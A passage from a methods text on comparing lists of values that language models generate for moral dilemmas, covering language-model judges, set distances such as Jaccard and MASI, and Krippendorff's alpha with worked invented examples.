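Klingefjord and colleagues combined embeddings with a language model to merge their values cards, which list what a person pays attention to when choosing. They started with an empty pool of standard cards. For each new card, their software embedded the list but not the title or summary, and retrieved similar cards from the pool. A prompted model then decided whether any of them expressed the same value. If one did, the participant saw the standard card and rated how well it represented them. Otherwise, the software added the new card to the pool.

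The model could merge two cards only if they met all four of these conditions:

- A person following either card would pay attention to exactly the same things.
- The writer of one card would feel that the other fully captured what they cared about.
- Both cards had roughly the same granularity and level of detail.
- The writers would regard any remaining difference as an oversight and agree to correct both cards.

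These conditions are much stricter than a test of whether two cards are similar. "Patient safety" and "safety" would fail the third condition. "Honesty" and "transparency" would probably fail the first, because only transparency involves attending to facts that nobody has asked about.

Afterwards, 95% of participants felt that their merged value represented them well. This is good evidence against careless merging, but people may accept a card that is only close to what they meant. The figure also doesn't measure missed merges, since a participant whose card wrongly stayed separate would still feel well represented. When a language model wrote the list, there is no participant to ask, so someone would have to check a sample of merges against the sentences that the extractor saved.

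### Four relations instead of two

A same-or-different question forces the judge to treat "patient safety" and "safety" as either identical or unrelated. Two-way entailment has the same problem. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) describes two accurate accounts of heating ice that failed the test because they presented the information in a different order.

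The four relations in *The AI Co-Ethnographer* allow for degrees. A match has a weight of 1.0, containment 0.7, partial overlap 0.5 and no match 0. Each item's score is the highest weight among its relations. The score for two lists is the average item score in the first list, plus the average in the second, divided by 2. Here is one way to classify the values in Runs A and C:

| Run A | Run C | Relation | Weight |
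|---|---|---|---|
| patient safety | safety | containment | 0.7 |
| loyalty to colleagues | loyalty | containment | 0.7 |
| honesty | transparency | partial overlap | 0.5 |
| professional duty | none | unmatched | 0 |
| none | fairness | unmatched | 0 |
| none | institutional trust | unmatched | 0 |

The weights add up to 1.9, so the average is 0.475 for Run A's four values and 0.38 for Run C's five. The final score is 0.43. If the judge could only answer "same" or "different", the score would be 0 if it rejected all three related pairs and 0.68 if it accepted them all.

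In an answer about a medication error, "safety" could mean the safety of patients rather than something broader than "patient safety". The pair would then match, and the score would rise to 0.50. People also find such cases hard to judge. In *Meaning Contracts* (2026), three annotators rated steps such as "document" to "written document" on a scale from clearly more specific to already assumed. They agreed with the researchers' classification 82.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65.

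The scoring rule also gives vague lists high scores. If a run listed only "ethics", a judge could reasonably decide that this one item contained every value in Run A. Every item, and the pair of lists as a whole, would then score 0.7, well above the 0.43 for Runs A and C. Along with the score, a study should report how many pairs had each relation and which item was broader.

*The AI Co-Ethnographer* used these relations to compare codebooks that two people and a language model had written for interviews with AI researchers. Three human evaluators classified the relations:

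| Codebooks compared | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A and Coder B | 0.493 | 0.647 | 0.611 | 0.584 |
| Coder A and the model | 0.563 | 0.620 | 0.730 | 0.638 |
| Coder B and the model | 0.582 | 0.623 | 0.429 | 0.545 |

The paper concludes from the mean scores that the model's codebook differed from the human codebooks about as much as those differed from each other. But each evaluator rated a different pair of codebooks as closest, and their scores for a single pair differed by up to 0.19, twice the largest gap between the means. When comparing Coder A's codebook with the model's, one evaluator classified 38% of relations as partial overlap and another classified none. A study that uses graded relations needs written rules and examples for each relation, especially partial overlap.

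### Verdicts that change

A judge may give a different verdict when the two items swap places. Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *The Order Effect*, asked two OpenAI models whether the sentences in 1,725 pairs were equivalent, then repeated the test with the order changed. GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.72, while GPT-4o mini's stayed at 0.67. More verdicts may have changed than these small differences suggest, because a verdict that becomes right can offset one that becomes wrong.

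Most recent tests instead ask a judge which of two responses is better, and their results differ on how serious the problem is. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that position bias has almost disappeared from the 2026 language-model judges it tested. But in *LLMAdBench* (2026), swapping two responses that contained advertising led to inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average across eight judges, and at least 24.4% of the time for every judge. Part of the difference may come from what each study measures. A measure of systematic bias can miss a judge that reverses many verdicts at random, because such a judge has no overall preference for the first position.

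Neither result gives an error rate for matching, because a judge deciding whether two items mean the same thing doesn't choose between positions. But close pairs are probably difficult in both tasks. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites earlier findings that position affects close comparisons most, and the equivalent in matching would be a borderline pair such as honesty and transparency.

To correct for this, the researcher can ask about every pair in both orders and put less trust in pairs with conflicting verdicts. For the four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), the first verdict agreed with the reference answer on 60–69% of stable pairs but only 47–51% of pairs that flipped. Dropping the unstable pairs filters out the instability without resolving it, according to *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), which tested judges of edited images. In a comparison of lists, a dropped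 pair would also count as a non-match.

It is better to have a person judge these pairs or to calculate the overlap both ways. Suppose a judge that accepts broader values as matches is given Runs A and C. It matches the safety and loyalty pairs but gives no clear answer on honesty and transparency. The Jaccard index is 0.29 if that last pair is counted as different and 0.50 if it is counted as a match.

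A judge can also give different verdicts when the same prompt is repeated. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) repeated identical comparisons at temperature zero, and one judge gave mixed verdicts on about 21% of items, another on about 7.5%. Rewording the judge's instructions can change verdicts too. The researcher should therefore test two or three wordings on pilot pairs and settle on one before the main study. For doubtful pairs, the researcher should collect several verdicts and save the majority verdict for reuse.

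### Matches that contradict one another

Sameness should be *transitive*, meaning that two items that both match a third also match each other. A judge's matches can break this rule, as can matches based on embedding similarity. For example, a judge might match "patient safety" with "safety", and "safety" with "staff safety", but not "patient safety" with "staff safety".

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) looked for cycles in which a judge preferred summary A to B, B to C, and C to A. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples had such a cycle, depending on the judge, but 33% to 50% of documents had at least one. The share of documents is higher because each had eight summaries, which form 56 triples. Even a 1% rate would put a cycle in 43% of documents if cycles were independent. A dilemma with 160 values from 40 lists has hundreds of thousands of triples.

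Transitivity violations that involve ties are closer to the problem in matching. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines one kind in which a judge rates A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C. According to research cited in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, ties account for 85–90% of transitivity violations in preference judgments.

Grouping software can hide these contradictions. To save time, Kuhn and colleagues compare each new answer with only one member of each existing group. In the earlier case, "transparency" matches both "honesty" and "accountability", but those two don't match each other. All three end up in one group if the software starts with "transparency", but "accountability" ends up in a separate group if it starts with "honesty". The pool of values cards similarly depends on order, because later cards are judged against earlier ones.

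Graded relations remove some contradictions, since "safety" can contain both narrower values without making them equal. *TransClean* (2025) describes a way to resolve the rest, taken from record matching. It runs the matcher on every pair that a chain of matches implies and uses the conflicts to find false matches. In the example above, it would check honesty against accountability and show that at least one of the three verdicts is wrong. A person can then decide which link to remove, or leave the three items separate if they overlap only partially.

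A model can also sort several items into groups in one prompt, as in *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025). If each item can belong to only one group, the result is transitive. But this may force "transparency" into one group or the other, so it's worth repeating the sorting with the items in a different order.

### A judge that shares the generator's habits

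If the model that wrote the lists also judges them, it may treat different words as interchangeable because it tends to use them that way. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) includes self-preference, a judge's favoring of its own responses, among the known failures of language-model judges. Treating its own words as interchangeable is a different error, and how often it happens hasn't been established.

A researcher can test whether a model is more lenient toward its own wording by having two models each judge both models' lists. Suppose Model X merges 30% of the borderline pairs in its own lists and 20% of those in Model Y's lists, while Model Y, judging the same pairs, merges 22% of those in X's lists and 20% of those in its own. Both judges merge more in X's lists, so those lists may contain more synonyms. But the difference is 10 points for Model X and only 2 for Model Y, which suggests that Model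 X is more lenient toward its own wording.

The simplest fix is to use a judge from a different company and hide which run and prompt each item came from. But a second judge isn't fully independent. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, many verdicts flipped on the same prompts for different judges, and the prompt explained about 40% of the variation in flips. Agreement between two judges therefore can't replace checking verdicts against human judgments.

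### Too many pairs

With n items, there are n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so doubling the number of items roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The pilot study has about 250,000 pairs of values, and asking about each in both orders would take about 500,000 calls. An embedding model runs only once per item, and comparing the resulting vectors takes little computation.

Retrieval, as in the values-card procedure, sharply reduces the number of calls. Comparing each of the 3,200 values with only its five nearest neighbors leaves at most 16,000 pairs, or 32,000 calls if the judge classifies each pair in both orders. This misses matches with distant wordings, so a researcher should also have the judge classify a random sample of the pairs that retrieval excluded.

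The judge can also compare several candidates at once. For each of Run A's four values, it could choose a match from Run C's five values or answer "none", which takes four questions instead of 20. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) cites a study of record matching in which selecting from a list raised F1 by 16 points over judging each pair alone. The candidates need to be shuffled, and the instructions must say whether an item can have more than one match.

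Earlier verdicts can also make some questions unnecessary. If "honesty" means the same as "truthfulness", and "truthfulness" differs from "loyalty", then "honesty" must differ from "loyalty". Inferring verdicts this way saves calls, but one wrong verdict can lead to many more, so it is safest for clear matches.

### Choosing among the three methods

| | Taxonomy | Embedding | Pairwise judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
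| Cost for the pilot's 3,200 values | a codebook and 3,200 coding decisions | 3,200 embeddings and a few hundred labeled pairs | 250,000 verdicts, or up to 16,000 after retrieval |
| Repeatability | fairly high with one coder model, lower across models | very high with one embedding model, but thresholds don't transfer to others | can vary with order, wording and repetition |
| Sensitivity to granularity | the categories fix it, and merging or splitting them can change the result | the score can't show which item is broader | the judge can record containment, but evaluators may disagree about it |
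| Typical error | hides differences within a category | matches opposites and related values, and misses distant wordings | gives contradictory verdicts on borderline pairs |

For three short lists like the nurse's, a person should judge all 56 pairs of values using the four relations. In a study the size of the pilot, embeddings can be used to find candidate pairs for a language model to classify, and people can check a sample. A taxonomy is better for counting how often each value appears or comparing models over time. If two methods give different results on whether a paraphrase changed the lists, the researcher should read the pairs they classified differently before trusting either result.

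## Computing agreement between sets

Matching shows which items two runs share, but a study with many runs and dilemmas needs to combine those results into one figure. A distance first measures how different two sets are, and a coefficient then compares the average distance between runs on the same dilemma with the distance expected by chance.

The examples below use the sets of codes that the invented codebook gave the nurse's dilemma:

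A = {Harm, Honesty, Loyalty, Duty}

B = {Harm, Honesty, Care, Duty}

C = {Harm, Honesty, Loyalty, Fairness, Trust}

Estimating chance requires at least one more dilemma. In the second, also invented, a town has to decide whether to clear a forest to build housing. The codebook needs two new categories for it, Nature and Welfare (the living conditions of the public, as distinct from Care for particular people). Runs A and B again share a prompt, and Run C uses a paraphrase:

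A = {Welfare, Nature, Fairness}

B = {Welfare, Nature}

C = {Welfare, Nature, Fairness, Trust}

### Three distances

*Jaccard distance* is 1 minus the Jaccard index. The nurse's Runs A and B have an index of 0.60, so their distance is 0.40.

*Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation* (Passonneau, 2006) defines MASI, which multiplies the Jaccard index by a weight. The weight is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has something the other lacks, and 0 if they share nothing. The nurse's Runs A and B overlap, but neither contains the other, so their MASI similarity is 0.60 × 1/3, or 0.20, and their distance is 0.80.

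*Hamming distance* is the fraction of codes in the codebook that appear in only one of the two sets. The nurse's Runs A and B differ on two of the nine codes, Loyalty and Care, so their distance is 0.22.

| Pair | Jaccard distance | MASI distance | Codes that differ, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, A–B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Nurse, A–C | 0.50 | 0.83 | 3 |
| Nurse, B–C | 0.71 | 0.90 | 5 |
| Forest, A–B | 0.33 | 0.56 | 1 |
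| Forest, A–C | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Forest, B–C | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.71 | 2.33 |

Jaccard and MASI distances can rank pairs differently. By Jaccard distance, Runs A and B on the nurse are closer than Runs B and C on the forest (0.40 against 0.50). MASI reverses the order (0.80 against 0.67) because everything in the forest's Run B also appears in Run C, while on the nurse, Run A has Loyalty where Run B has Care. MASI's order makes sense if a short list is a long list that stopped early.

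MASI's weights also make it sensitive to small errors. If an extractor wrongly added Care to the forest's Run B, Run B would no longer be a subset of Run C. The Jaccard index for the two runs would fall from 0.50 to 0.40, but MASI similarity would fall from 0.33 to 0.13.

### Codes that both lists leave out

Of the three measures, only Hamming distance counts a code missing from both lists as agreement. The nurse's three runs use seven codes in total, and pairs of runs differ on an average of 3.33 of them, giving a raw agreement of 0.52. Adding Nature and Welfare to the codebook raises the agreement to 0.63 without any change to the lists, because none of the runs uses either code.

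The effect can be much larger. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) gives an example in which three annotators look for 31 types of bias in four sentences from news articles. Raw Hamming agreement is 0.91. Excluding the 20 types that no annotator used lowers it to 0.76.

A shared absence is evidence of agreement only if both sides considered the code. Menzner and Leidner give the example of aircraft engineers with a checklist of possible defects, where an unticked box means an engineer looked for that defect and didn't find it. A model that writes a free-text list isn't given the codebook, so leaving Nature out of a hospital case doesn't show that it considered Nature and rejected it. Hamming distance suits a different design, in which the model is given all nine codes and answers yes or no to each.

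It can also give odd results for short lists. An empty list would differ from the nurse's Run A on four codes, while Runs B and C differ on five even though they share Harm and Honesty.

The pilot study's variance calculation also used Hamming distance, since it counted how often two lists differed on a component. Shared absences don't change each source's share of the total variance, because adding unused components divides every variance by the same larger number.

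### Why the usual kappas don't fit

The best-known agreement coefficients are Cohen's kappa, for two coders, and Fleiss's kappa, for any fixed number. Both have the same form:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Both kappas require each coder to choose exactly one category per item (Moons and Vandervieren, 2023, *Measuring Agreement Among Several Raters Classifying Subjects into One-or-More (Hierarchical) Nominal Categories*). Fleiss's kappa also requires the same number of annotations for every item (*Counting on Consensus*, 2026).

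Fleiss's formula gives nonsense when applied to lists. For each item, it adds up x(x − 1) over the categories, where x is the number of coders who chose the category, and divides by n(n − 1), where n is the number of coders. In the nurse's dilemma, all three runs chose Harm and Honesty, two chose Loyalty, two chose Duty, and one chose each of the other categories. The sum is 6 + 6 + 2 + 2, or 16, and dividing by 3 × 2 gives an observed agreement of 267%.

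Treating each whole set as a single category makes the formula work, but it discards most of the information. All six sets in the two dilemmas are different, so observed agreement would be zero even though every set for the nurse dilemma includes Harm and Honesty.

Another approach calculates agreement on each code separately and combines the results. A simple average of the kappas fails if there is a code that neither coder uses, because that code's kappa is undefined. The guidance for NVivo, a program for qualitative research, recommends averaging the observed and chance agreement over all codes and then calculating a single kappa. Moons and Vandervieren cite a simulation from 2008 in which this pooled kappa was almost always closer to the true value than the average kappa was. However, the pooled kappa still works for only two coders.

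An older adjustment to Cohen's kappa treats several labels on one item as a sign that the coder couldn't decide on one. In simulations by Menzner and Leidner, annotators who agreed perfectly scored an average of 0.04 to 0.38 on this measure, depending on how common the labels were. The adjustment is wrong for moral dilemmas, where a good answer should name more than one value.

Cohen's kappa is also a poor fit here because it estimates chance agreement from each coder's own tendencies, such as choosing Loyalty often. Two runs of one prompt have no separate tendencies, because they are random draws from the same model. We could swap the run labels A and B in one dilemma and not the other without changing the data. A suitable coefficient should therefore pool all the runs when it estimates chance agreement.

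### Krippendorff's alpha

*Krippendorff's alpha* pools the runs and accepts any distance between sets. To derive it from the formula for kappa, replace each agreement with 1 minus a disagreement. The numerator becomes chance disagreement minus observed disagreement, and the denominator becomes chance disagreement. Dividing gives:

alpha = 1 − D_o ÷ D_e

Here the runs are the coders, and the dilemmas are the items they code. D_o, the observed disagreement, is the average distance between two runs on the same dilemma. D_e, the expected disagreement, is the average distance between two lists drawn without regard to which dilemma they answer. If runs on the same dilemma are no more alike than lists drawn this way, alpha is 0.

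The six lists in our example form 15 pairs. Six of these pairs compare lists for the same dilemma and appear in the table above. Their Jaccard distances add up to 2.698, so D_o is 2.698 ÷ 6, or 0.450.

The other nine pairs compare a list about the nurse with a list about the forest. In seven of these pairs, the lists share no codes, so the distance is 1. The nurse's Run C shares Fairness with the forest's Run A, which is one of the seven codes in the two lists combined, so the distance is 0.857. The nurse's Run C shares Fairness and Trust with the forest's Run C, two of seven codes, so the distance is 0.714. The nine distances add up to 8.571.

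Taking chance over all pairs gives a D_e of (2.698 + 8.571) ÷ 15, or 0.751, and an alpha of 1 − 0.450 ÷ 0.751, or 0.40. Taking it only over pairs from different dilemmas gives a D_e of 8.571 ÷ 9, or 0.952, and an alpha of 0.53. The same steps with the other distances complete the table:

| | Jaccard | MASI | Hamming (nine codes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed disagreement | 0.450 | 0.710 | 0.259 |
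| Expected, all 15 pairs | 0.751 | 0.874 | 0.548 |
| **Alpha, all pairs** | **0.40** | **0.19** | **0.53** |
| Expected, 9 pairs across dilemmas | 0.952 | 0.984 | 0.741 |
| **Alpha, across dilemmas only** | **0.53** | **0.28** | **0.65** |

Two dilemmas are far too few to support a conclusion about any model. The expected disagreement depends almost entirely on how little the forest dilemma has in common with the hospital dilemma, so replacing the forest dilemma with a second hospital one could change every alpha in the table.

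The same six lists produce alphas from 0.19 to 0.65, so an alpha means little unless the study reports which distance it used and how it calculated chance disagreement. A higher alpha also doesn't show that a distance is better. Braylan and colleagues suggest evaluating distances with a measure based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Here, we compare the distances between lists for the same dilemma with those between lists for different dilemmas. The largest gap is 0.89 for all three distances, so they separate the two kinds of pair equally well. The alphas differ because each distance scores partial overlap differently.

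The Jaccard version of alpha has a much older equivalent, a kappa that Mezzich and colleagues proposed in 1981. It takes the average Jaccard index within items as observed agreement and the average over all pairs of lists as chance agreement. For our example these are 0.550 and 0.249, so kappa is again 0.40.

#### Separating wording from noise

An alpha over all three runs mixes repeated runs with paraphrased ones. We can separate them by calculating D_o once for same-prompt pairs and once for different-prompt pairs, then dividing each by the same D_e, calculated over all pairs. The Jaccard distance averages 0.367 over the two same-prompt pairs and 0.491 over the four different-prompt pairs, which gives alphas of 0.51 and 0.35. The alpha of 0.51 is the noise floor, and the drop of 0.16 is the apparent effect of the paraphrase.

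It is important to use the same expected disagreement (D_e) for both alphas. If each group of lists had its own D_e, the alphas could differ even when the observed disagreement is the same.

### Two conventions for chance

Published descriptions differ on which pairs of lists to use when estimating chance agreement. Menzner and Leidner describe standard alpha as drawing two different lists from the whole collection, so both can come from the same item (here, a dilemma). Braylan and colleagues call it standard to compare only lists from different items. They reason that expected distances should resemble those between random answers, and that answers to different items are a reasonable stand-in for random ones.

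If every dilemma has the same number of runs, the share of all pairs that fall within a dilemma is:

share = (runs − 1) ÷ (runs × dilemmas − 1)

In our example that share is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. These pairs are closer together than the rest, so including them lowers D_e and alpha. With 20 dilemmas and three runs each, the share is 2 ÷ 59, or about 3%. If the average distances stayed the same, the two Jaccard alphas would be 0.52 and 0.53. The choice of convention therefore matters mainly in small studies.

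A single dilemma can't produce a useful alpha under either convention. If chance covers only pairs across dilemmas, there are no pairs from which to compute D_e. If it covers all pairs, D_o and D_e are equal, so the alpha for the nurse's dilemma alone would be 0 however similar the lists were, or undefined if they were all identical. A study of one dilemma has to report the average distance itself and compare it with the noise floor.

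Computing chance agreement over all pairs is the better default because it follows Krippendorff's definition. Tamme and colleagues did this too, estimating chance agreement from the full distribution of code sets within each interview theme.

### Agreement on each code

Unlike the other distances, Hamming distance is a sum over codes, so we can calculate alpha for each code separately and see how these values combine into the overall figure. For a single code, two lists differ if only one of them includes it. The *prevalence* of a code is the share of all lists that include it.

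| Code | Lists with the code, of 6 | Pairs within a dilemma that differ, of 6 | Alpha | Weight in the overall alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, Honesty, Welfare, Nature | 3 each | 0 | 1.00 | 12% each |
| Fairness | 3 | 4 | −0.11 | 12% |
| Loyalty, Duty | 2 each | 2 | 0.38 | 11% each |
| Trust | 2 | 4 | −0.25 | 11% |
| Care | 1 | 2 | 0.00 | 7% |

Trust appears in two of the six lists, so 8 of the 15 pairs of lists differ on it (2 × 4), which gives an expected disagreement of 0.533. Among the pairs that answer the same dilemma, 4 of 6 differ, which gives an observed disagreement of 0.667. Alpha is 1 − 0.667 ÷ 0.533, or −0.25. It is negative because the two lists that name Trust answer different dilemmas.

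The weighted average of these alphas is 0.53, which equals the overall Hamming alpha with chance computed over all pairs. Menzner and Leidner prove that this equality holds in general. In their framework, each code's weight is proportional to its expected disagreement, 2p(1 − p), where p is its prevalence. The overall coefficient therefore contains no information beyond the separate codes, even though it appears to measure agreement on whole sets. It can't show, for instance, that Loyalty and Care tend to replace each other.

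The table is more informative than the 0.53 because it shows that the runs agree perfectly on the two most obvious concerns in each dilemma and disagree on everything else.

#### Rare and universal codes

Two lists that omit a rare code count as agreeing on it, so its raw agreement is high even if no two lists both include it. Care has a raw agreement of 4 out of 6, or 0.67, but an alpha of 0. With equal numbers of runs, any code that appears in only one list has an alpha of 0, because its observed and expected disagreement are equal.

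Rare codes also have little influence on the overall figure. A code in 1% of lists has a weight of 0.02, compared with 0.50 for a code in half of them. If a paraphrase made the model stop mentioning future generations, a value it already rarely mentioned, the overall Hamming alpha would hardly change.

The same happens to codes that every list has. If the study contained only hospital cases and every run named Harm, the expected disagreement for Harm would be 0, so its own alpha would be undefined and its weight would be 0, even though the runs agreed about it perfectly. Codes that no list uses drop out for the same reason. This is why removing the 20 unused types of bias from the example by Menzner and Leidner lowered raw agreement but left their coefficient unchanged at 0.23.

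Researchers interested in a particular rare value should therefore report its prevalence and how often both runs in a pair list it when at least one does. Both runs list Trust in 0 of 4 such pairs and Fairness in 1 of 5.

Two alternatives to alpha, Gwet's AC1 and PABAK, give higher scores when codes are rare because they define chance agreement differently (PABAK always sets it at 0.5). These higher scores aren't evidence of better agreement. When Menzner and Leidner simulated annotators who assigned each label at random with a probability of 20%, the average scores were −0.01 for their alpha-like coefficient, 0.53 for AC1 and 0.36 for PABAK. At a probability of 80%, uncorrected MASI similarity averaged 0.79, so random lists can look very similar if the codes are common enough. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the model of chance in advance and reporting the others only as a check.

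The lower end of the scale also depends on prevalence. Three runs can't all disagree about a yes-or-no choice, since at least two must give the same answer. With the code frequencies in our example, the lowest possible Hamming alpha is −0.15, so a value slightly below zero would be close to the worst possible result.

#### A related kappa

The main coefficient in *Multi-Label Agreement* differs slightly from alpha because it lets the random draw pick the same list twice, which lowers D_e. With six lists, alpha's D_e is 6/5 as large, and the paper's coefficient is 0.43 when alpha is 0.53. With 60 lists, the ratio is 60/59, and the two coefficients are nearly equal.

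Moons and Vandervieren had reached the same formula by generalizing Fleiss's kappa. Their version can also give codes different weights and handle subcategories. Suppose the codebook divides Duty into obligations and accountability. Run A has the obligations subcategory and Run B has the accountability one. Run C never named Duty, so the formula leaves it out of the comparison between subcategories. Each subcategory gets a third of a main category's weight, because only two of the six lists could have chosen it. The coefficient falls from 0.43 to 0.33 because it now counts the disagreement about the kind of duty as well as the agreement about Duty itself.

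### Alpha without a taxonomy

Alpha requires only a distance between lists, so researchers can compute it from embeddings without a codebook. One option is the nearest-item distance described earlier, which averages how far each item is from its closest counterpart in the other list. Suppose this distance averages 0.30 between runs on the same dilemma and 0.55 between lists from different dilemmas. If the second figure is used as the disagreement expected by chance, alpha is 1 − 0.30 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.45.

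The expected disagreement corrects for the low embedding distances that even unrelated lists can have. Alpha would stay the same if another embedding model halved every distance, but it would fall to 0.33 if that model added 0.20 to every distance. Alphas from two embedding models are therefore comparable only if the models' distances differ by a constant factor.

Braylan and colleagues require a distance measure to work on lists from different dilemmas, because otherwise the expected disagreement can't be calculated. A language-model judge that receives the dilemma as context may not meet this requirement, since the two lists have no common context. Embeddings and codes meet it easily.

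Comparing stakeholders across dilemmas may be uninformative, because the patient in the nurse's dilemma and a patient in another hospital case are different people. If stakeholders match only when they are the same party, nearly every distance across dilemmas is 1. Chance correction then has almost no effect, and alpha is close to the average Jaccard index within dilemmas. For a meaningful correction, the researcher would have to compare types of stakeholder, such as patients, employers or future people.

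The distance must also never be negative, must be the same in both directions, and must be zero only for identical lists. With bare labels, nearest-item distance can be zero for lists that differ in meaning, such as two that use "fairness" in opposite senses.

The last requirement is the *triangle inequality*: the distance between two lists can't be greater than the sum of their distances to any third list. Nearest-item distance violates it. Suppose one run lists only honesty, another lists only loyalty, and the distance between the two values is 1. A third run that lists both is 0.25 from each of the first two runs, even though those two are 1 apart. Long lists therefore appear close to everything, so a paraphrase that makes the model write longer lists could raise alpha without making the runs agree more.

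Braylan and colleagues assume the triangle inequality but don't test whether alpha needs it, and alpha can be calculated without it. A sensible precaution is to check whether alpha is higher for prompts that produce longer lists. Another is to match items one to one, as described earlier, and use the Jaccard distance of the result. This penalizes unmatched items fully, but the researcher has to choose a threshold again.

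### Ranked lists

All the distances so far ignore order. If the prompt asks for values in order of importance, two runs that list the same values in opposite orders have identical sets but disagree about which values matter most.

Moons and Vandervieren describe Kraemer's 1980 method for ranked lists. Each code in a list is ranked by its position, and the codes left out all get the average of the remaining ranks, which is (C + k + 1) ÷ 2 for a codebook of C codes and a list of k. *Spearman's correlation*, the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks, measures how similar two lists are. In the formula for kappa, the average correlation between lists for the same item replaces observed agreement, and the average over all pairs of lists replaces chance agreement.

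Suppose the nurse's runs had listed their values in order of importance. With seven codes, the ranks are:

| | Harm | Honesty | Loyalty | Care | Duty | Fairness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Run B | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Run C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 4 | 5 |

The correlation is 0.65 for Runs A and B, 0.79 for A and C, and 0.39 for B and C. Run A is closer to Run C than to Run B, the reverse of the Jaccard result, because Runs A and C agree on the top three values, while Runs A and B already differ in third place.

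Omitted codes also affect the correlation. Adding Welfare and Nature to the codebook raises it from 0.65 to 0.68 for Runs A and B, because both runs omit them. The method makes sense only if the prompt calls for a ranking, because the order of an ordinary list may reflect only the order in which people appear in the dilemma.

### Missing runs and empty lists

Alpha can handle runs that are missing because a call failed or the budget ran out, since it uses whatever pairs exist. In *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (Wongpithayadisai, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues, 2025), each recording had between three and eight annotators, who could each choose several emotions. The paper used alpha with MASI because kappa couldn't accommodate either the varying number of annotators or the multiple emotions.

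When dilemmas have different numbers of runs, a plain average over all pairs gives too much influence to those with more runs. A dilemma with eight runs has 28 pairs, while one with three runs has 3. Krippendorff's formula divides each pair's weight by one less than the number of runs on that dilemma, so that every list counts equally. A dilemma with only one run has no pairs and must be left out.

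Recording a missing run as an empty list can change alpha considerably. Suppose Run B on the nurse's dilemma failed. Without it, the Jaccard alpha over all remaining pairs is 0.42, close to the original 0.40. If the software records the failure as an empty list, Run B has a distance of 1 from every other list, and alpha falls to 0.26. That figure would be correct if the model had answered that no values were at stake, but here it would count a technical fault as moral disagreement. Alpha can't correct for a pattern in the missing runs. If the model refuses whenever it would have named a controversial value, the remaining lists will agree more than the full set would have.

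The Jaccard index is undefined for two empty lists (0 ÷ 0). Counting them as identical, as Tamme and colleagues did, is reasonable if the model addressed the question in both runs and identified nothing to list. In the earlier example of ten runs, four of which produced no values, the average agreement is 21 of 45 pairs (0.47) if two empty lists count as agreement and 15 of 45 (0.33) if they don't. When empty lists are common, a study should report how often they occur and calculate agreement with and without them.

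Leaving out whole dilemmas can change alpha even more than leaving out runs. Wongpithayadisai and colleagues raised alpha from 0.41 to 0.69 by keeping only the 14,182 of 27,854 recordings on which annotators agreed most. This is a reasonable way to select clear examples for training a speech recognizer, but it would bias a comparison of runs.

The calculation scales easily. The pilot study's 800 lists form 319,600 pairs, but many of the lists will have identical codes. Software can calculate the distance between each pair of distinct sets once and multiply it by the number of times that pair occurs, as the formula in the Thai study does.

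### Choosing a distance

| Question | Measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| How much do two runs have in common? | Jaccard | treats a shorter list and a conflicting list alike |
| Do runs name different concerns, or does one just name fewer? | MASI | one extra code can change the score sharply |
| Do runs make the same yes-or-no decision about each code? | Hamming | counts shared absences, so the model must have considered every code |
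| Which codes do runs disagree about? | alpha for each code, with its prevalence | unstable for rare codes and undefined for universal ones |
| Do uncoded lists express similar ideas? | embedding-based list distance | may favor long lists, and depends on the embedding model |
| Do runs put the same concerns first? | rank correlation | needs a prompt that asks for a ranking |

For free-text lists, Jaccard distance is usually the best main measure, because the model never saw the codebook and its omissions are hard to interpret. MASI is a useful second measure if paraphrases change list length. If the gap between identical and paraphrased prompts is large with Jaccard distance but much smaller with MASI, the paraphrase probably made the lists longer or shorter without changing which concerns come up. The researcher should choose the main distance before seeing the results, as with the codebook.

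## Interpreting the score: chance, uncertainty and incomplete lists

The six invented lists have a Jaccard alpha of 0.40. Researchers who use alpha to check human coders usually look for at least 0.80, and accept values down to 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Those thresholds suit simpler data than lists of values, so a score below them doesn't necessarily mean that the lists for the nurse and the forest are too inconsistent to use.

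### Why the customary cut-offs don't carry over

The cut-offs work best when coders choose from a few fixed categories and each item has one right answer, because careful coders should then nearly always agree. But two lists of values can both be reasonable and overlap only partly. Braylan and colleagues explain that alpha is high only when distances within items cluster near 0 and distances between items cluster near 1, which is very rare for complex answers. Krippendorff called 0.667 the "lowest conceivable limit", but they say he didn't expect such guidelines to extend to data like translations.

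Their main example comes from 2,490 English translations of 250 Japanese sentences. They plotted the distances among translations of three of these sentences. Translations of the same sentence were clearly closer to one another than to translations of the other two, yet alpha was only 0.35.

Alpha can be this low because it compares two average distances and ignores how the individual distances spread around them. If distances average 0.4 within items and 0.6 between items, alpha is 0.33, whether the two sets of distances overlap heavily or hardly at all. Tamme and colleagues, whose models reached alphas of up to 0.92, treat the conventional thresholds only as context because those thresholds don't establish that repeated calls to related models are valid.

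### Sigma and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap

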